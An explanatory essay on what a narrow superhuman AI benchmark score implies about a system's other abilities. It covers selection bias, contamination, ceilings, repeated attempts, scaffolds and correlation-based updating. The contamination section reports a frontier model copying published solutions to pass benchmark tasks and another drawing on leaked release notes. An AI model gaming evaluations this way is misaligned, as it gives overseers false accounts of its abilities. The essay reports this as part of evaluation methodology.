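# What one superhuman AI result says about the system's other abilities

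## The inference problem and the ideas it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can outperform every human at one task and be ordinary, or useless, at others. A narrow superhuman result is performance above the best people on one task or a small family of tasks. Evaluators often have such a result before they know much else about the system, and must decide how much it should change their view of the system's untested abilities.

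How much we can infer from a superhuman result depends largely on the kind of system. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go, but it made no sense to ask it to do anything else, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that chess programs likewise lack both the data and the design to succeed in any other domain.

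A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt almost anything a user can put into words, so evaluators test it on many tasks. Epoch AI maintains a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it first fitted to scores on 39 tests. Its later list, *Included benchmarks*, covers 59 tests and 264 models. A superhuman score on one test might reflect a broad ability that will show up elsewhere, or a lot of work by the developer on that one task.

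The evaluator's question can be put more exactly. Call the task with the known score A and the untested task B. The ability that B requires is the target skill. Given a score of x on A, what should the evaluator believe about performance on B? A good answer is a spread of probabilities over the possible results on B, which statisticians write as

P(B | A = x, K)

The vertical bar means "given", and K stands for everything else the evaluator knows, such as how the developer trained the system. The score on A matters only to the extent that it changes the evaluator's belief in B from P(B | K), the belief without the score. The evaluator already knows that AlphaGo cannot take in a question about chemistry, so no result at Go changes the estimate of its ability in chemistry. For a language model, K leaves B largely uncertain.

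### How developers build and test language models

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "spoon" a very low one. The model acquires this ability in pretraining. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, developers feed the model vast amounts of text with the next word hidden, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true next word more probable. If the text includes recipes, court judgments and chess commentary, the model learns patterns from all three, even though nobody set out to teach it those subjects.

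Later training is more targeted. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked examples, such as algebra problems with full written solutions. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model using rewards for its own attempts. A developer might have the model try one algebra problem a hundred times, check the answers with a program, and adjust the model to make the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. Both methods let a developer raise one ability on purpose, which matters when interpreting a single high score. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest that SFT and some forms of RL may make a model's abilities more uneven, but they present this as something to investigate.

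A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. For example, GSM8K has more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right.

### The statistical vocabulary

A raw score means little until one knows how other test-takers did. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and a z-score counts how many standard deviations a particular score lies above or below that average:

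z = (score − average) / standard deviation

Morris and colleagues give a worked example from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong school students. In 2025 the human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score was (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. If the human scores follow a bell curve, that is roughly the top 2 or 3% of entrants. The same model got 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Its z-score there was −1.02, well below the human average.

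Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If ten models finish in the same order on a coding test and a chemistry test, the rank correlation between the tests is 1. If the order on one test doesn't help predict the order on the other, the rank correlation is about 0 and the skills are decoupled. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a high median rank correlation of 0.73.

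When many tests all correlate with one another, a single number per test-taker can reproduce much of the table of scores. Imagine a class in which pupils who do well in French also tend to do well in history and mathematics. Give each pupil one overall number and you can guess most of their marks fairly well. That number is an estimate of the general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores. In its simplest form the model is

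score on A = (loading of A × general factor) + specific component of A

The loading is how strongly the test's score depends on the factor. The specific component is the part of the score that the factor does not account for, such as the effect of a summer in Lyon on one pupil's French score. A general factor summarizes the pattern in a table, and finding one does not by itself show what produced that pattern.

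The last idea is updating. A prior is what the evaluator believes before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the belief afterwards. Suppose an evaluator gives a new model a 20% chance of being able to do task B, and that among comparable models, 80% of those that can do B reach score x on task A, as do 20% of those that cannot. Out of 100 such models, 20 can do B, and 16 of these reach x. Of the 80 that cannot do B, 16 also reach x. So half of the models that reach x can do B, and if the new model reaches x, the evaluator's belief should rise from 20% to 50%.

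If x is instead equally common among models that can do B and models that cannot, the belief stays at 20%, even if only one model in a thousand ever reaches x. A rare score raises the estimate for B only if it is more common among models that can do B than among those that cannot.

### What "superhuman" can mean

The word "superhuman" doesn't specify which humans the system has beaten. The loosest meaning is "above the average person", and even that requires defining the average. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) counts only adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English.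 It reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform 100% of humans. It places AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero at that top level, and AlphaGo and the chess computer Deep Blue one level lower, among systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

The gaps between these standards are large. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, places groups of people on the same kind of statistical scale that Epoch AI uses for models, but based on mostly technical and scientific tests. The average person scored 0.55, skilled generalists (people with an advanced education in a field other than the one tested) 1.54, specialists in the tested field 2.54, committees of specialists 2.97, and top performers, such as prize-winning mathematicians, 4.53.

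The gap between an expert and a top performer is about twice the gap between a skilled generalist and an expert. A committee of experts falls well below the top performers, so "better than a team" can be an easier standard than "better than the best person", depending on who is in the team. These numbers are rough because most groups have two to four data points.

The comparison also depends on how the scores of human teams are combined. For *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, Epoch AI invited around forty strong mathematics students and subject experts to a competition in 2025. Eight teams had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark that runs from undergraduate to research level. The average team solved 19%, and OpenAI's model o4-mini-medium solved 22%. Together, the teams solved 35% of the problems, including every problem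 the model solved. But this combined score overstates human performance relative to the model's, because it counts up to eight attempts at each problem and the model had only one. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score for the competition was around 20 to 30%, a range that includes the model's score.

Some tests cannot show superhuman performance because people can already get the maximum score. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to score 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants, all of them under 20, also got full marks, according to *Наздогнав людей* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The model matched the best contestants, but its score cannot show whether it was better than them.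 *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) argues more broadly that the human baselines behind many "super-human" claims are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support them.

The choice of comparison group also changes how surprising a score looks. In *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* (2026), the Canary Institute estimates that only about 1 in 600 young Americans qualifies for the AIME. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was in the top 2 or 3% of those qualifiers, about two standard deviations above their average. Among all young Americans, the same score would be about 1 in 26,000, or nearly four standard deviations above average. This assumes that nobody outside the contest would have done as well, which surely underrates some people who never entered. The Institute puts a perfect Olympiad score at 1 in 8 million.

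To judge what a score implies about another skill, an evaluator needs to know how common the score is among AI systems that have that skill, compared with AI systems that lack it. These odds measure rarity among humans, which is the wrong quantity for this purpose. For a person, a 1-in-8-million mathematical result would justify some confident guesses about how well they could learn physics. But a pocket calculator beats all eight billion of us at long multiplication, and nobody infers from this that it has other skills.

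### Jaggedness

A jagged profile is a pattern of abilities whose highs and lows differ sharply from the human pattern. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth, even though human abilities are uneven. The observation is older than language models. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation while basic perception took a great deal, so machines could excel at tasks people find hard and fail at tasks people find easy. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

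The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, described in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped popularise the term, as Toner notes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. In the experiment, access to OpenAI's GPT-4 made the consultants faster and better at 18 realistic tasks. On another task, chosen to lie beyond the model's abilities, 84% of those working without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60% and 71% in the two groups that had it.

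Jaggedness is a problem for inference because people are used to judging other people. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about where objects are in a room, but this kind of inference routinely fails for AI models. The Yale Review's essay goes further and argues that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a related conclusion from IQ tests. Whatever those tests predict about people depends on correlations found in humans, so a high score doesn't justify assuming that a model has the other abilities that accompany such a score in people.

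That is a good argument against applying human correlations to AI systems, but it does not show that AI systems have no correlations of their own. Epoch AI's median of 0.73 comes entirely from AI models. The two findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles. For its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, Morris and colleagues calculate 2.29 and 0.47. The newer model was better at both tasks, which fits a positive correlation across models, but by human standards both models were much stronger at mathematics than at the puzzles. An evaluator who knew only the mathematics scores could have guessed correctly which model was better at the puzzles, but could still have badly overestimated how well either would do.

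### Two pictures of why scores rise together

There are two broad explanations for why AI models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. In the common-ability picture, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything, including things the developer never thought about. In the separate-abilities picture, each ability needs its own data and training. Models improve across the board because customers want models that do many things, and developers pay for all of the work at the same time. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds.

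A table of benchmark scores looks much the same either way. In the earlier example of a class where the pupils who are good at French are also good at mathematics, they may have a general aptitude for school, or their parents may be paying for tutors in every subject. We can't tell which from the marks alone. For most pupils, both explanations lead to the same prediction, but the predictions differ greatly for a pupil whose parents have paid only for a mathematics tutor.

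A system with a narrow superhuman result may be like that pupil. If the common-ability picture is right, a very high score on A should raise the estimate for B even when the developer did no work on B. If the separate-abilities picture is right, the score is only indirect evidence about B, because a developer with the money and skill to reach that level on A has probably worked on B as well. In that case, an evaluator who already knows what the developer worked on learns almost nothing about B from the score. The right picture could also differ between pairs of tasks. For example, mathematics and programming might draw on a shared ability that contributes little to visual puzzles.

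## Checking what the extreme score measures

Before using a score on task A to estimate ability on task B, an evaluator needs to know what produced the score on A. Luck or earlier exposure to the test can inflate a score, sometimes so much that the corrected score is unremarkable. If the score is still extreme after correction, the evaluator also needs to know whether the test was hard enough to measure the system, how many attempts the system had, and what software or people helped it.

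### Selection

People usually hear about a result because it is extreme, and some extreme results are luck. Imagine 20 systems with exactly the same ability, whose scores differ only by chance and follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The expected value of the highest of n such independent scores is

E(highest) = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

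Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the chance that a single score falls below z. The expected top score is about 1.87 standard deviations above average for 20 systems and about 3.24 for 1,000. Someone who sees only the top scorer of the 20 would therefore expect a score almost two standard deviations above average, even though that system is no better than the other 19.

The same thing happens if a developer gives one system 20 tests and announces the best result, or builds 20 versions and announces the best one. *NitiBench+* (2026) cites an audit of the public chatbot ranking Chatbot Arena that found developers testing dozens of private variants and publishing the best.

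Real systems do differ in ability, so the right estimate lies somewhere between the average and the observed score. Suppose true abilities vary around an average m with variance T, and luck adds variance N (variance is the square of the standard deviation). If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the ability behind an observed score x is

m + [T / (T + N)] × (x − m)

If ability and luck contribute equally to the variance, the fraction is one half, and the estimated ability for a score 3 points above average is 1.5 points above average. If luck contributes only a tenth of the variance, the estimate is 2.7 points above average. This adjustment toward the average is called shrinkage, and for the 20 identical systems, where T is zero, it moves the estimate all the way to the average.

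Statisticians call the overstatement of a winner's ability the winner's curse. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe it in online experiments, where companies try many changes and keep the best. The bias grows with the noise and with the threshold a result must pass, and is smaller when the true effect is large. They warn that Bayesian shrinkage corrections are sensitive to the assumed spread of true values.

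*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much selecting the highest scorer inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Two of the 173 systems on its leaderboard tied for first place at 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller random samples of the tasks, picked the winner on each sample, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling, they estimated that the leaders' score was inflated by 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

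Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation in the winner's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. If there is a selection effect, the winner does worse on fresh items from the same source. When Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark and rescored them on the other half, the error averaged 2.38 points, and their correction reduced it to 0.73.

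A few percentage points matter a great deal when a system has only just passed the best human, but they cannot account for the gap when a system solves 90% of problems and the best person solves 50%.

The very top of a leaderboard is a poor guide to general ability for other reasons too. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks. The researchers estimated each model's general factor while controlling for influences such as who submitted it, then reranked the models. Only one model from the original top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. An evaluator who wants to predict a model's other skills therefore shouldn't read much into first place.

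### Contamination and training aimed at the test

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. It is especially damaging to a claim of superhuman performance because it raises the model's score but not the human score.

The most direct check is to compare old public items with fresh ones. For *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran models on mathematics competitions soon after the organizers released the problems. They found strong signs of contamination in the widely available 2024 AIME, but the top models also performed impressively on harder contests from 2025.

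In *AlgoBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 82.4% of programming problems published in 2020 on the first try, but 63.8% of those from 2024. The benchmark also contains newly written variants of the same problems, and on these the model's success rate hardly depended on the age of the source: about 44% for 2020 and 41% for 2024. Memory is therefore a likelier explanation for most of the decline than the older problems being easier. The variants may also be harder than the originals, so not all of the gap between 82% and 44% should be attributed to memory.

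Newer models can show the same pattern. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers became known on a specific date, and the models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate when that date fell before their training cutoff. *GIM* (2026) compared public and private questions across 47 model configurations and found no sign of inflation. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, found that scores on its public half ranged from 0.8 points lower to 9.6 points higher than on its other half. It treats these gaps as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of memorization.

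Contamination often doesn't change how models rank against each other. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 public models on original questions and again on paraphrases, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, the correlation between the full ranking and the ranking on clean questions was only 0.532. The results likely differ because Xiao and Cheng studied older models on four famous benchmarks, which were probably in all the models' training data to a similar degree, whereas models with different cutoffs have been trained on the outcomes of different questions. Even when contamination doesn't change the ranking of models, it can still inflate their scores relative to people's.

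A published training cutoff doesn't prove that a model never saw the test problems. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) explains that the cutoff usually refers to pretraining, and that developers can add newer material afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a cutoff of January 2025, but Google released it seven months after the July 2025 physics olympiad on which it got full marks, so its later training could have included the problems. Only a test that appears after the model's release avoids this risk.

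Contamination can also occur without copied text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found them for every item in one coding benchmark and for 76% of the items in another.

They then trained three models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at the rate they had found in real training data. Accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. Scores on a related detective-story benchmark mostly stayed flat, although Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so a small real gain might not have shown up. In a separate experiment, though, training on reworded coding problems raised the score on a second coding benchmark from 55.3%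 to 67.0%.

Contamination is hard to separate from training aimed at the test, because a model that has practiced hundreds of MuSR-like stories really is better at MuSR-like stories, including new ones. A private set of MuSR items would therefore not detect the problem, and Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related control benchmark alongside the main one. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one.

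OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the setting from later release notes. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a score much above 84% would be suspicious.

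OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. They also report that one frontier model copied published solutions on 351 tasks it appeared to have solved. When they blocked access to those solutions, the model solved only 237 of them.

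### Ceilings

A test measures ability best when the system gets some items right and some wrong. To see why, suppose that a model's expected score s depends on its general capability C through an S-shaped curve:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and k sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The steepness of the curve at any point is k × s × (1 − s). If observed scores scatter around the curve by a typical amount N, the resulting uncertainty about capability is roughly

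uncertainty in C = N / (k × s × (1 − s))

The value of s × (1 − s) falls from 0.25 at a score of 50% to 0.0475 at 95%, so the same scatter in scores produces about five times as much uncertainty about capability at the higher score.

In a fit to Epoch AI's data, a score of 50% on the hardest, private tier of FrontierMath corresponds to an ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, and a score of 95% corresponds to 176, plus or minus 4. The model that scores 95% is clearly better, but we know its ability much less precisely. The margin of 4 is probably too wide, because the calculation assumes the same scatter everywhere and real scores scatter less near the ends of the scale. If the scatter came only from which questions happened to be on the test, the margin would be about 1.7.

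A perfect score gives no upper limit on ability. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated test-takers and steadily raised their ability until a quarter answered everything correctly. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from about 0.55 to 0.28. A more sophisticated statistical model did not help, because test-takers who get everything right produce identical data.

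Scores near a test's maximum can hide large differences between models. On the 642 repaired tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9%. On the 51 hardest tasks, they solved 90.2% and 58.8%. Dan and colleagues chose those 51 partly because models had failed them, so the scores on them don't measure performance on typical programming work.

Benchmarks saturate quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that MathArena's original competitions did so within a year. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found that even on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, measurement precision dropped substantially in the range where the strongest two or three models score.

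The first two problems make a system look better than it is, but a ceiling usually makes it look worse. The evaluator should treat a near-perfect score as a lower bound on the ability and look for harder items.

### Number of attempts

Some tasks need only one success. If a computer can check each answer cheaply, a developer can let a system try thousands of times and keep the answer that works. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

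1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each of 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Someone who sees only the successful attempt may think the system can usually solve similar problems.

In practice, extra attempts help less than the formula suggests, because problems differ in difficulty. In *AlgoBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 56.5% success rate with one attempt and 80.0% with five. With an independent 56.5% chance of success on every attempt at every problem, five attempts would have raised the rate above 98%. The model must have had almost no chance of solving some problems, however often it tried. GPT-4o's rate was 72.7% with either one attempt or five.

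Whether the best attempt or the typical one matters depends on the use. Coey's *On Jaggedness* (2026) gives a correct proof and a new drug or material as examples where the best case matters, because one success resolves the problem. In other work, the worst case matters most. A chatbot that talks sensibly to millions of people can still do terrible harm in one conversation. Here, more attempts make a failure more likely. If each of 5,000 actions has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only 0.7%.

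Coey adds that judging an uneven system only by its worst performance can also be misleading, because by the time its weakest skills match people's, its average and best performance will far exceed theirs.

Before inferring that the system has another skill, the evaluator should ask whether the new task also allows a correct answer to be picked out from many attempts. A system that found a proof after 5,000 attempts may do equally well on another problem with a reliable automatic checker. But 5,000 drafts of legal advice are of little use, because nobody can easily tell which one is right.

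The evaluator therefore needs the success rate per attempt as well as the best result. Balunovic and colleagues, for instance, averaged four answers per problem. Developers often leave such details out. *Benchmark Contamination* found that only 13% of the documents it examined gave the elicitation budget, which is the effort spent getting the model to perform well.

### The model or the whole system

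A published score is usually credited to a model, but the model rarely produced it alone. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, supplies tools, manages what the model reads and controls when it stops. A search procedure may generate and compare many possible answers. People may also help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, as saying that he guided Claude's approach to its November 2026 proof until near the end.

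Changing the scaffold can barely affect the score or change it by several points. Dan and colleagues ran three models under three scaffolds each. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also reports differences of 0 to 8 points, but the amount of text a model processed per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

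Other comparisons show much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites swings of up to 11 points for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and of nearly 48 points for one model on a smaller version of that test. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate on customer-service tasks changed by 26.7 points, but this was four tasks out of 15, so chance may account for some of the difference.

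These results conflict less than they seem to, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were both already solving at least 95% of the tasks, which left little room for a better scaffold to help. The effect of a scaffold also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, where 1 is perfect agreement, and estimated 0.852 for one benchmark and 0.151 for another, though the second figure is very uncertain. The paper recommends testing a model under several scaffolds to learn about the model itself. If people will use the model and scaffold together, the combination is the right thing to measure.

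An evaluator also has to ask which parts of the system would help with task B. An automatic proof checker doesn't help with medical diagnosis, but a general tool for running code might help with both statistics and physics. If most of the performance on task A came from a component built for that task, the score should change the estimate for task B very little, even if the system's model is general.

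| Check | Sign of a problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The winner does worse on new items from the same source | Retest on new items, or shrink the score toward the average |
| Contamination and targeted training | Scores drop on fresh or reworded items, or a related benchmark stays flat | Use tests newer than the model, and add a control benchmark |
| Ceiling | Several systems score close to the maximum | Treat the score as a lower bound and add harder items |
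| Number of attempts | The success rate rises sharply with more attempts | Report the rate per attempt, and match the conditions of task B |
| Model or system | The score changes with the scaffold or without human help | Test several scaffolds, and remove parts that task B cannot use |

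## Calculating how far one score should move another estimate

Once an evaluator trusts the score on task A, they can use it to estimate the score on task B. If the scores on both tasks follow bell curves, this takes one multiplication. The estimate depends on the correlation between the two skills, and it can be badly wrong for extreme scores if the scores don't follow bell curves.

### The basic rule

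Express both scores as z-scores relative to other AI systems. If the scores are jointly normal (the two-dimensional version of a bell curve) and have correlation r, we can split B into a part that follows A and a part that doesn't:

B = r × A + √(1 − r²) × E

E stands for everything that affects B but has nothing to do with A, and it also follows a standard normal distribution. The square root keeps the variance of B at r² + (1 − r²), or 1. If a system scores x on A, the first part becomes r × x, while the second is as uncertain as it was before. So

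expected B = r × x

standard deviation of B = √(1 − r²)

For a system that scores four standard deviations above average on A, the rule gives:

| Correlation r | Expected B | Standard deviation | Chance that B exceeds +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13% |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 12% |
| 0.68 | 2.72 | 0.73 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 3.60 | 0.44 | 92% |

The top row is also the forecast without the score on A. Compared with that forecast, even a correlation of 0.3 makes a result above +3 on B about 22 times as likely, but the system still has a 97% chance of falling short. The 22-fold increase may justify a test if B is a dangerous ability, but the 97% matters more to someone who wants to rely on the system for B.

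The 0.68 is a rank correlation, used here only for illustration. Malevergne and Sornette's *Investigating Extreme Dependences* gives a formula for converting a rank correlation to r in the normal model. With that formula, r would be 0.70, which raises the chance in the table from 35% to 38%.

These z-scores compare AI systems with one another, so to tell whether +3 on B is superhuman, the evaluator has to find out where the best human would fall on the same scale. If B is long multiplication, the best human might be at −5, and almost every system would be superhuman, even one with a poor score on A. If the best human is at +6, a system that scores +4 on A has about a 4-in-a-million chance of being superhuman at B, even with r = 0.68.

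### Where the correlation comes from

The one-factor model explains r in terms of general ability. Write g for the general factor, a and b for the loadings of the two tasks, and scale everything to a standard deviation of 1:

A = a × g + √(1 − a²) × (specific component of A)

B = b × g + √(1 − b²) × (specific component of B)

If the specific components are independent of g and of each other, g is the only thing the two scores share. Multiplying the equations together and averaging over systems leaves only the term a × b × g², and g² averages 1. So

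r = a × b

If A has a loading of 0.8 and B has a loading of 0.85, for example, their correlation is 0.68. A score of +4 on A then implies a general ability of 0.8 × 4, or 3.2. That implies a score on B of 0.85 × 3.2, or 2.72, so the estimate shrinks at both steps.

Since no loading can exceed 1, r can't be larger than the smaller of the two loadings. If A has a loading of only 0.3, it is a weak guide even to a task that measures general ability perfectly. The product a × b can also underestimate the correlation if the tasks share something besides general ability. Two programming tests, for example, probably share some programming knowledge.

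Noise in the test lowers r further. Suppose the underlying abilities have a correlation of 0.85, but luck accounts for 36% of the variance in scores on A. The correlation between the observed score on A and the ability on B is then 0.85 × √0.64, or 0.68. If luck also accounts for 36% of the variance in scores on B, the correlation between the two observed scores is 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.54. The 0.54 figure is the right one for predicting the score on B, but it understates how well the score on A predicts the underlying ability.

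An evaluator who has already shrunk the score on A to correct for luck should use the correlation between abilities, 0.85. In this example, an observed +4 corresponds to an estimated ability of +3.2, and 0.85 × 3.2 is 2.72, the same as 0.68 × 4. An easy mistake is to multiply +3.2 by 0.68, which corrects for luck twice and gives 2.18, which is too low.

Noisier scores justify smaller updates under a range of distributions, not just the bell curve. Vaeth (2024), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, proves this for all symmetric, log-concave distributions of ability and noise. Log-concave distributions have thin tails, meaning extreme values become rare at least as fast as in an exponential distribution.

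### When the correlation itself is uncertain

Evaluators rarely know r. Suppose an evaluator thinks correlations of 0.3 and 0.68 are equally likely. The expected score on B is then 1.96, the average of 1.20 and 2.72. Using the average correlation, 0.49, gives the same result.

Putting r = 0.49 into the rule understates the chance of an extreme result. It gives a 12% chance that B exceeds +3, whereas averaging the 3% and the 35% gives 19%. The evaluator should therefore calculate the whole forecast for each plausible r, then average the forecasts, weighting each by how likely its r is.

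The variance of the combined forecast is

average of (1 − r²) + x² × (variance of r)

For x = +4 this is 0.72 + 0.58 = 1.30, so the standard deviation is 1.14, up from 1 before the evaluator saw the score on A. The score raises the estimate for B but also makes the evaluator less sure of it. Because x is squared, doubt about the correlation matters much more for an extreme score than for an ordinary one.

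In this model, the evaluator can't use the score on A alone to estimate the correlation r, because scores on A follow the same bell curve whatever the value of r. The evaluator can only learn about r from systems tested on both tasks, or from knowledge of how the skills work.

### Why the best at one task is rarely the best at another

The tallest people aren't the best basketball players, even though height helps. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) explains why this pattern is so common. Too much height may sometimes be a handicap, but the pattern appears even when more of a trait is always better.

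Lewis imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two traits are independent. For every 10 people who are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are about 500 who are 3 above. Both groups are equally conscientious on average, so the smarter group is richer on average. But the most conscientious of the 10 will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3.0. Adding the two traits gives 5.5 for the richest person in the smarter group and 6.0 for the richest in the larger group.

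The same thing happens with AI systems. If we test 1,000 systems on A, the winner will score about +3.24 on average. With r = 0.68, its expected score on B is +2.20, and about 14 of the 1,000 systems would typically do better. If we know nothing else, the winner on A is still the best single guess for the winner on B, but that guess is probably wrong.

Lewis also gives the example of a score of +4 that predicts only +2, but calls the multiplier of 0.5 an "R-square". The rule uses r, not its square. For a score of +4 and a correlation of 0.68, using the square by mistake would give an estimate of 1.85 instead of 2.72.

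According to the LessWrong discussion of *Why the tails come apart*, when two systems are compared, the chance that the one that is better at A is also better at B is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or about 74% for r = 0.68 and 60% for r = 0.3. For larger groups, one reader's simulations suggested that r has to be above about 0.95 for the same item to top both lists at least half the time.

Statisticians describe the limiting case with a coefficient of tail dependence. This is the value approached by the share of systems in the top 1% on A that are also in the top 1% on B, as both cutoffs tighten to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. In the normal model, the coefficient is zero for every correlation below 1, as Malevergne and Sornette note.

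We can see the decline at ordinary values of x. For a system that scores exactly x on A, the chance of scoring at least x on B is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

x × √((1 − r) / (1 + r))

With r = 0.68, this chance is 33% at x = 1, 19% at x = 2, 10% at x = 3 and 4% at x = 4. A score of +4 on A is still highly informative, because it raises the chance of a score above +4 on B from about 0.003% to 4%. Zero tail dependence can therefore coexist with a very large update, but it does mean that as scores on A become more extreme, a shrinking share of the systems with those scores do equally well on B.

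Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, can reverse this. If the two scores follow a joint Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed model, and r is still 0.68, the chance of an equally rare result on B is about 37% however extreme the result on A (this probability is called the coefficient of tail dependence).

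Malevergne and Sornette show that in a one-factor model, an extreme score almost always comes from the shared factor if that factor has a heavier tail than the specific component. If the specific component has the heavier tail, an extreme score is almost no evidence that the factor is extreme. They study stock prices, where the factor is the market as a whole. On October 19, 1987, companies as different as IBM, Eastman Kodak and Apple all lost a lot of their value.

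If the general factor has a heavy tail, AI developers will occasionally build a system with far more general ability than the existing range would suggest, perhaps because of a new training method. An extreme result on A would then be a reason to expect extreme results elsewhere. If the heavy tail is in the specific component instead, developers will occasionally achieve something extraordinary on one task alone.

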